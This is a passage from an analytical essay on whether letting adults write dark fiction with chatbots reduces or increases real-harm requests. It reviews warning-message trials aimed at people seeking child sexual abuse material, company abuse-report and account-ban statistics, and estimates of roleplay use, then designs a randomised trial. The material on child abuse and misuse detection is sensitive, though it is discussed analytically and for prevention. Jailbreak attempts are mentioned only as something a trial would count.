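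Character.AI filtered sexual content for everyone, which led to the complaints on Reddit described earlier. In November 2025 it also stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. An adults-only outlet wouldn't have served those teenagers, so their response is weak evidence about whether such an outlet reduces misuse. Their response still matters for their safety, since some may have moved to services with weaker age checks.

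Reddit posts are a poor way to trace any of these people. Chang and colleagues review research suggesting that romantic relationships with companions such as Replika are highly sensitive to changes in the model or in moderation. But their own Reddit data wouldn't show what happened to someone who left and stopped posting, and the data end in August 2025, before Character.AI's ban. The number of people who could move is large, since a survey they cite found that as many as 19 per cent of American adults had used AI for romantic or sexual purposes.

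### Randomised trials of warnings

Besides permitting something or silently refusing it, a service can show a warning that explains the risk or offers help. Most research on warnings concerns people looking for sexual images of children or similar material, and this research includes the only randomised trials in this area.

For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues built a bodybuilding website called GetFit and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. The website carried an advertisement for "Just Barely Legal", a made-up site that promised pornography with women who had only just reached adulthood. The 419 people who clicked this advertisement didn't know they were in an experiment. A computer sent some straight to the site's entrance page and showed the others one of four warnings first. The researchers then recorded who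 clicked "enter", which led only to a maintenance notice.

Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73 per cent tried to enter. Of the 99 who were warned that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest, 48 per cent tried to enter, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime-prevention programmes. The warning therefore deterred about a third of those who would otherwise have tried. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 percentage points.

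The second trial involved real-world harm more directly. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised another fake site, "Swap My Babe", which offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Without a warning, 60 per cent of those who clicked the advertisement tried to enter, compared with 43 per cent of those who first read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. When the same text came with a short animation of a man being arrested, 38 per cent tried to enter.

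Offering help can also reduce attempts. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), three-quarters of those who saw no warning tried to enter a "barely legal" site, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw a therapeutic or deterrent message. The deterrent message had the largest effect, and adding a picture to a message didn't make it more effective.

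These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that telling people not to do something usually makes them want it more. They also suggest that much of this interest is weak. Someone who stops after reading a one-sentence warning probably didn't need a substitute, at least at that moment. The same seemed true of many Grok users.

An important weakness of the trials is that a warning also puts an extra screen between the user and the site. Some men may have left because the interruption gave them time to think, whatever the message was. Threats and offers of help both worked, as one would expect if the interruption itself had some effect. A group that saw an extra screen with a neutral message would have helped separate the effect of the message from that of the interruption. The researchers also recorded only one decision on one website, so a man who clicked "exit" could have then searched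 for the same thing elsewhere.

### Warnings on Pornhub and the dark web

Pornhub has used warnings on a much larger scale. From February 2021, British users who entered a search term linked to child sexual abuse saw a warning and a link to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022 Pornhub added the reThink chatbot, which gave scripted answers and directed people to the same service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), several of whom had run the trials, evaluated the chatbot in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*.

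Searches that triggered Pornhub's warning became less common over the two years studied. In July 2021, when there was a warning but no chatbot, about 101 of every 100,000 searches triggered the warning. A year later, with the chatbot running, the number was 80. In July 2023, when Pornhub had switched the chatbot off for about a month, it was 88.

A small benefit from the chatbot would produce this pattern, but Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off. The data don't cover the period before the first warning, so they can't show the warning's own effect. Other causes, such as people learning which words to avoid, could also have contributed to the decline.

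Nearly 82 per cent of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues take this as a sign that many people stopped, and they may be right. But a session was the activity linked to one browser cookie, so someone who cleared their cookies after each of ten visits could appear as ten people who had each searched once and stopped. Some of the searches were also ambiguous, such as "young teen", which could mean a 19-year-old, though others, such as "child porn", left little doubt about what the user wanted.

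The evaluation also recorded behavior closer to substitution than anything seen after the closures. In about 797,000 sessions, the user's first action was a search that triggered the warning. These users searched far less than others who triggered it at some point, but watched about as many videos. So most of them stayed and watched legal pornography when they failed to get what they had searched for.

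Advocates of outlets could reasonably cite this, but it is far from showing that the legal videos prevented anything. These users already had access to the videos when they searched for something else. Scanlan and colleagues don't know whether the users later went to another site or to the dark web, and they had no comparison group that saw the warning without access to legal pornography.

Few people took up the offer of help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline traced 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, to the project. A service like this could still be worth running if it kept even a few of them from abusing a child.

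The response was much greater on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes an experiment there that covered more than 3 million blocked searches over 140 days. About 12 per cent of the warnings led to a click for help, and the rate rose from about 9 to 16 per cent after the organisation redesigned and rotated them. Pornhub's warnings led to about one visit for every 5,700 displays. One possible reason is that Pornhub's users had thousands of legal videos in front of them, while Ahmia's users had a blocked search and a link. If so, a lawful alternative might keep some people from seeking help as well as from seeking abuse material. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and a click doesn't show that anyone stopped searching.

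Google changed the format and wording of its warning in several countries, which provides some evidence on repeated searches. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) set out to test whether Google's warnings deter such searches, using the company's logs. According to *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026), people triggered the new version again within the same session less often than the old one. This is better evidence of deterrence than clicks for help, but it doesn't cover what people did afterwards or on other sites.

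Most of the people interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* after an arrest for image offences had never come across an online warning. Those who had seen one said it hadn't stopped them. These interviews can't show how often warnings succeed, because anyone who heeded one in time is less likely to be in the sample.

A chatbot could use warnings in much the same way. If a user asked for a sexual picture of a classmate, it could refuse, explain that making one may be a crime and offer to write about an invented adult instead. The trials suggest that the warning would deter some people. They can't show whether the offer of fiction would have any further effect, because they never gave one group a lawful alternative and withheld it from another. A warning would make little sense for the novelist's amputation scene, because writing it isn't a crime.

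## What company misuse figures show and what a trial would need

AI companies can see what their users ask for before and after a refusal, so they could answer much of this question from their own records. But most of what they publish covers either sexual material involving children, which a fictional outlet would still exclude, or the number of accounts they have closed.

### Reports of child abuse material

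American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to a letter from one of its policy heads to two senators (Park, 2024). It counted 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, the latest figure on its *Trust & transparency* page.

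The number of reports rose 79-fold in the first jump, but the number of pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report contained more than three items in 2024 and about one in 2025, which suggests that OpenAI had started filing items separately. OpenAI also warns that one user can lead to several reports, and that it may report the same image again if the image appears in another account.

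ChatGPT also had about four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). Adjusted for that growth, reports per user rose 20-fold and items per user rose sixfold. Either increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or more people uploading pictures of any kind.

OpenAI says some of these users upload abuse images and ask for a detailed description. Others upload them into the plot of a sexual roleplay, or ask for stories in which minors are abused. OpenAI bans people for writing such stories, but it says it reports these accounts to NCMEC when apparent abuse material is involved. A user who only asked for a story could therefore lose their account without adding to the 126,597.

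Some users combine roleplay with real abuse images, so fiction does not replace real material for everyone. But OpenAI hasn't said how many users do this, or how many asked for the stories and never uploaded anything, so these cases don't show whether fiction usually leads people toward real abuse material or away from it.

### What counts as an AI report

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, although many readers took the figures to mean a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had been scanning its model training data and ticking the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. Other companies ticked the same box for text requests,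 uploads and newly generated images.

Amazon sent about 1.1 million reports of suspected child abuse material in 2025. After human review, it judged 99.6 per cent of them to be false alarms and confirmed 4,376, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The 1.1 million total, the largest figure in the debate about AI and child abuse, therefore had almost nothing to do with what people asked chatbots.

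NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the reports that other companies sent that year. All the numbers are minimums.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse files with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and prompting for abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
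| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

About 40 per cent of these reports were too vague to classify. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 182,000 for offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material, which is the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000. No category covers written fiction.

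xAI's figures have a different problem. It sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and more than 127,000 in the first 16 weeks of 2026, Fernández (2026), one of its executives, told the Senate. That is about three times as many a day. The New Year surge of sexualised images on X probably contributed. But xAI had also invested in detection and, by 10 January, had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users because the originals lacked details the police needed. Fernández didn't say how many of the resubmissions, if any, were in the 2026 total. More than 90 per cent of xAI's reports had at first been unusable for that reason, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

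Google sent 53,000 CSAM reports in 30 days in the summer of 2026. Brooks (2026) writes in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* that about 11 per cent of the reports, but only 6 per cent of the files, contained something Google's software tagged as likely AI-generated. The software tags images wherever they came from, so neither percentage measures misuse of Google's own chatbot. Automated systems found 99.57 per cent of the content that Google reported in the second half of 2025, so the number of reports can change when the software improves.

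### Banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the number of accounts it bans, whatever the reason. That number rose from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
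| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The eightfold rise in Claude bans over six months doesn't show that misuse rose eightfold, because Anthropic's stated grounds for bans also changed. In the figures for early 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) also listed its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude. The total can now include both fraudsters and people who use Claude for homework from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't give a breakdown.

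The accuracy of bans may also have changed. Anthropic overturned about 3 per cent of appealed bans in late 2025 and nearly 11 per cent in early 2026. It may have banned more people wrongly, or judged appeals more generously. Most banned users never appeal, so the share of all bans that were mistaken is unknown.

Ban totals count accounts, and one person can have many. OpenAI says some people it has banned return with new accounts, and a spammer who opens 500 accounts could add 500 to the total. If an outlet led a thousand ordinary users to stop using jailbreaks, one such spammer could hide half the improvement.

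Anthropic's child-safety figures are more specific, but they mostly measure uploads. Of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 84 per cent came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The total can't be compared directly with the 5,005 for the previous six months, which counted pieces of content, not reports.

Anthropic also publishes threat reports, including one about a cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI. Such cases are useful for learning about serious attackers' methods, but they can't show how common these attackers are, because investigators choose which cases to describe.

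### How much people use AI for roleplay

Estimates of how much people want roleplay differ even more than the misuse figures. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* put games and roleplay at 0.4 per cent of messages. In a study of emotional uses of Claude the same year, Anthropic put companionship and roleplay together at less than 0.5 per cent of conversations. But *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that roleplay made up about 52 per cent of the traffic to open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models from different companies. About 15 per cent of the roleplay was adult content.

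Part of the difference comes from who uses each service. Open-weight models often have weaker filters, which attracts people who want roleplay, and OpenRouter's customers include many developers and enthusiasts. The studies also used different units. OpenAI counted messages, Anthropic counted conversations, and OpenRouter counted tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

Counting tokens gives long conversations more weight, because a model normally rereads the whole conversation with each new message. In a roleplay of 50 exchanges that each add 200 tokens, the model processes 200 tokens for the first exchange, 400 for the second and 10,000 for the last, or 255,000 in all. That is as many tokens as it would process for 1,275 people who each had a single 200-token exchange. If the roleplayer and those 1,275 people were a service's only users, roleplay would account for half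 of its tokens, about 4 per cent of its messages and less than 0.1 per cent of its conversations and users.

As with the chat logs, estimating how many people an outlet might affect requires the number of users, which can't be determined from OpenRouter's token counts or Anthropic's conversation counts. Token counts are even less useful for measuring harm, since a request for a phishing email may be one line long.

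OpenRouter's categories are also rough. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't read any conversations, so they relied on a Google program that labelled the first 1,000 characters of a small sample of prompts. The users sampled had agreed to this in return for a discount. Prompts labelled "Adult" counted as roleplay, so a question about sex might be included, while much ordinary fiction went into a separate creative writing category.

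One trend in the OpenRouter data looks like displacement. In May 2025, closed models such as Claude handled about 70 per cent of roleplay on the platform. By late autumn, their share had fallen to 42 per cent, while that of Western open-weight models had risen from 22 to 43 per cent. Users may have moved to avoid filters, but open-weight models were also improving and were often cheaper. A closed model's share can also shrink without any users leaving if new users choose other models.

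### When reports rise and misuse falls

Even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a company's misuse totals when several things change at once. In this invented example, a company starts allowing dark fiction after the first year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million |
| Real-harm requests | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Requests per million users | 200 | 150 |
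| Share that the company detects | 30% | 60% |
| Requests it reports | 6,000 | 18,000 |

The published number triples, even though the share of users who make a harmful request falls by a quarter. A critic would blame the fiction for the rise in the total, while an advocate who knew the rate per million users could credit the fiction for the fall in that rate. The advocate's claim would be hardly better supported, because the 100 million newcomers may be more law-abiding than the early enthusiasts.

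OpenAI changed several of these things within a few weeks in autumn 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test, the tool would have flagged 48 per cent fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. A total based on flags could therefore almost halve even if abuse did not change. OpenAI is also adding a warning and a 24-hour pause in ChatGPT access for people who seek such material. These measures could reduce attempts.

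OpenAI also changed its approach to violence. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which a user of any age seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. If the system mistakes some war novelists for people fixated on violence, the change would also tighten the rules on fiction.

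*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be far more useful for this debate if it gave the number of people who made real-harm requests, the number of active users and an estimate of how many requests went undetected. Those figures would fix most of the problems in the table, but they still wouldn't allow a comparison between people who have an outlet and similar people who don't.

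### Designing the missing trial

A company could make that comparison by inviting adults who want dark fiction, randomly giving half of them access to it, and keeping the existing rules for the rest. OpenAI already plans to check ages. In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), it promises adults a secure way to prove their age for adult features, and it treats users of uncertain age as under 18.

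A trial should randomly assign people rather than accounts, so that anyone who returns after a ban stays in the same group. The analysis should include everyone in the outlet group, even those who never try the fiction. People who write ten stories a week probably differ from those who lose interest after one, so comparing only the keen users with the other group would mix the outlet's effect with those existing differences.

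Volunteers who don't get access to dark fiction may be annoyed and try more jailbreaks than if they had never been offered it, which would make the outlet look better than it is. This bias is harder to remove, but the company could tell all volunteers that access will open in random order over a year, which should annoy them less than a refusal. It could also check whether jailbreak attempts in the waiting group rise after the invitation.

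Both groups need the same definition of a real-harm request, written before the trial starts. A request would count whether the user asked plainly or through a character, and whether or not the model answered. Reviewers would judge requests without knowing which group they came from. They would separately count the conversations that broke the old rules on fiction, so that allowing those conversations wouldn't be mistaken for a fall in misuse.

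Using the same detection software for both groups isn't enough to make the counts comparable. The software may flag a man asking how to track his ex-wife's phone but miss the same question in the twelfth chapter of a thriller. The outlet group will have more thrillers, so the software could miss more of its harmful requests. Reviewers would need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations from each group to estimate how many harmful requests the software had missed.

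The trial should record what people do after a refusal, including whether they rephrase the request, try a known jailbreak or drop the subject. To look for escalation, researchers would compare how many people in each group with no record of harmful requests make their first one. A year would be a sensible length because people may behave differently once the novelty fades.

People can also use other chatbots. If many in the waiting group get their fiction from them, the two groups will behave alike even if fiction has a large effect. If people in the outlet group take their harmful requests to a service with weaker safeguards, their records will show a fall in misuse that didn't happen. Researchers could ask some members of both groups to share their browsing records, as Brown and colleagues' volunteers did in the study of Pornhub's withdrawal. Anyone planning a crime would be unlikely to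 agree, so this would work better for tracking fiction use than harmful requests.

Even if this trial were run perfectly, it would miss some effects of a public launch. It covers only existing users, so it can't measure how many people with bad intentions would join after reading that the rules had changed. It also can't show whether people would stop using jailbreak forums, because both trial groups have access to the same forums. A company could study these effects by launching the outlet in some countries before others, but the comparison would be much less precise.

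### How many people it would take

The size of the trial depends mainly on how many people make real-harm requests, which nobody outside the companies knows. Let *p*₁ be the share who make at least one during the trial without the outlet, and *p*₂ the share with it. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

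The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if the outlet has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. If 1 per cent of people make a harmful request and the outlet reduces this by a fifth, to 0.8 per cent, the calculation is:

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0079) / 0.002² ≈ 35,000 people in each group

If only 1 person in 10,000 makes such a request, the same reduction needs a hundred times as many:

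7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.00008) / 0.00002² ≈ 3.5 million people in each group

In both cases, about 350 people would be expected to make harmful requests in the group without the outlet and 280 in the group with it. How small an effect a trial can detect depends on the number of such people, and the trial needs millions of participants only to include enough of them. A company should therefore measure *p*₁ for a month or two, without changing any rules, before deciding whether the trial is feasible.

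These figures are optimistic because they assume that the outlet reduces the rate by 20 per cent across everyone assigned to it. If it has that effect only on people who try the fiction, and half of the group never tries it, the overall fall is 10 per cent. The trial then needs about 148,000 people in each group instead of 35,000.

A small harmful effect would be even harder to detect. In the earlier example comparing substitution with escalation, fiction did as much harm as good if it led one new user in 2,500 to make a harmful request. Detecting an increase that small from a base rate of 1 per cent would take about 990,000 people in each group, even if everyone offered the fiction used it. A trial of 70,000 people could therefore find no escalation even if the outlet did more harm than good.

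The company could run a smaller trial by recruiting people who have already tried to misuse the service. If 5 per cent of them would make a harmful request, about 6,700 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 4 per cent. This would be a good test of substitution, because these people have harmful requests that fiction could replace, but a poor test of escalation among the far larger number of users who have never asked for anything harmful.

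False alarms could also hide the effect in a large trial. If only 1 person in 10,000 makes a harmful request and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, each group of 3.5 million would contain about 35,000 people flagged by mistake. The difference that matters, about 70 people, would be hard to detect because chance alone would typically move the gap between the groups by more than 250. Reviewers would have to check the flags by hand, and Amazon's experience is a reason to do so before publishing anything.

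No trial could be large enough to show whether fictional outlets reduce attempts to get help with weapons capable of mass killing. If one user in 10 million seriously sought such help, detecting a 20% drop would take 3.5 billion people in each group. The case for keeping working instructions out of fiction has to rest on other grounds, such as how much damage one successful attempt would do.

### Consent and stopping early

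The trial wouldn't require anyone to help a criminal, because the model would refuse real-harm requests from both groups and the company would warn, ban or report people as it does now. The main result should be the number of people who make at least one harmful request, not the total number of requests, since someone banned after one can't make a second on the same account.

Participants' consent does not cover the people they might stalk or defraud. This objection is serious if there is good reason to expect the fiction to cause harm. It is weaker if the company would otherwise change the rule for everyone at once, because that would expose far more people to the same risk and the company would learn much less. Some opponents, including McGlynn and colleagues, also object to simulated rape whatever its effect on later behaviour, and a trial's results would not address that objection.

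Users also face risks. OpenAI's advisers worried about unhealthy attachment and suicide, so researchers should track distress and compulsive use alongside misuse, keep people in crisis out of the trial and let anyone leave. They should also limit who can read the conversations, since a leaked record of someone's sexual fantasies could seriously harm them.

People who intend fraud are unlikely to sign a form that lets researchers read their messages, so a trial that asks for consent would recruit unusually harmless volunteers and need more of them. A company could instead include everyone by releasing the outlet to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and publishing only totals from the monitoring it already does. That would give a more representative answer, but few users would regard a line in the terms of service as consent to an experiment. Telling all verified adults about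 the study and letting them opt out seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the outlet itself stays opt-in.

An independent committee should see the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial. For early checks, it would need stricter thresholds than the usual 5 per cent, set in advance. If it used the 5 per cent test at each of five evenly spaced checks, it would find a significant difference at least once about 14 per cent of the time, even if the outlet had no effect.

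It would be sensible to require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because wrongly continuing the trial could hurt other people much more than wrongly ending it would hurt the adults who lost their stories. If 1 per cent of people normally make a harmful request, about 35 people in each group would have made one by the time each group had 3,500 people with complete records. If 60 people in the outlet group had done so, the committee should stop the trial, because chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred trials. The committee should also pause the trial after a single credible attack planned with the help of the permitted fiction.
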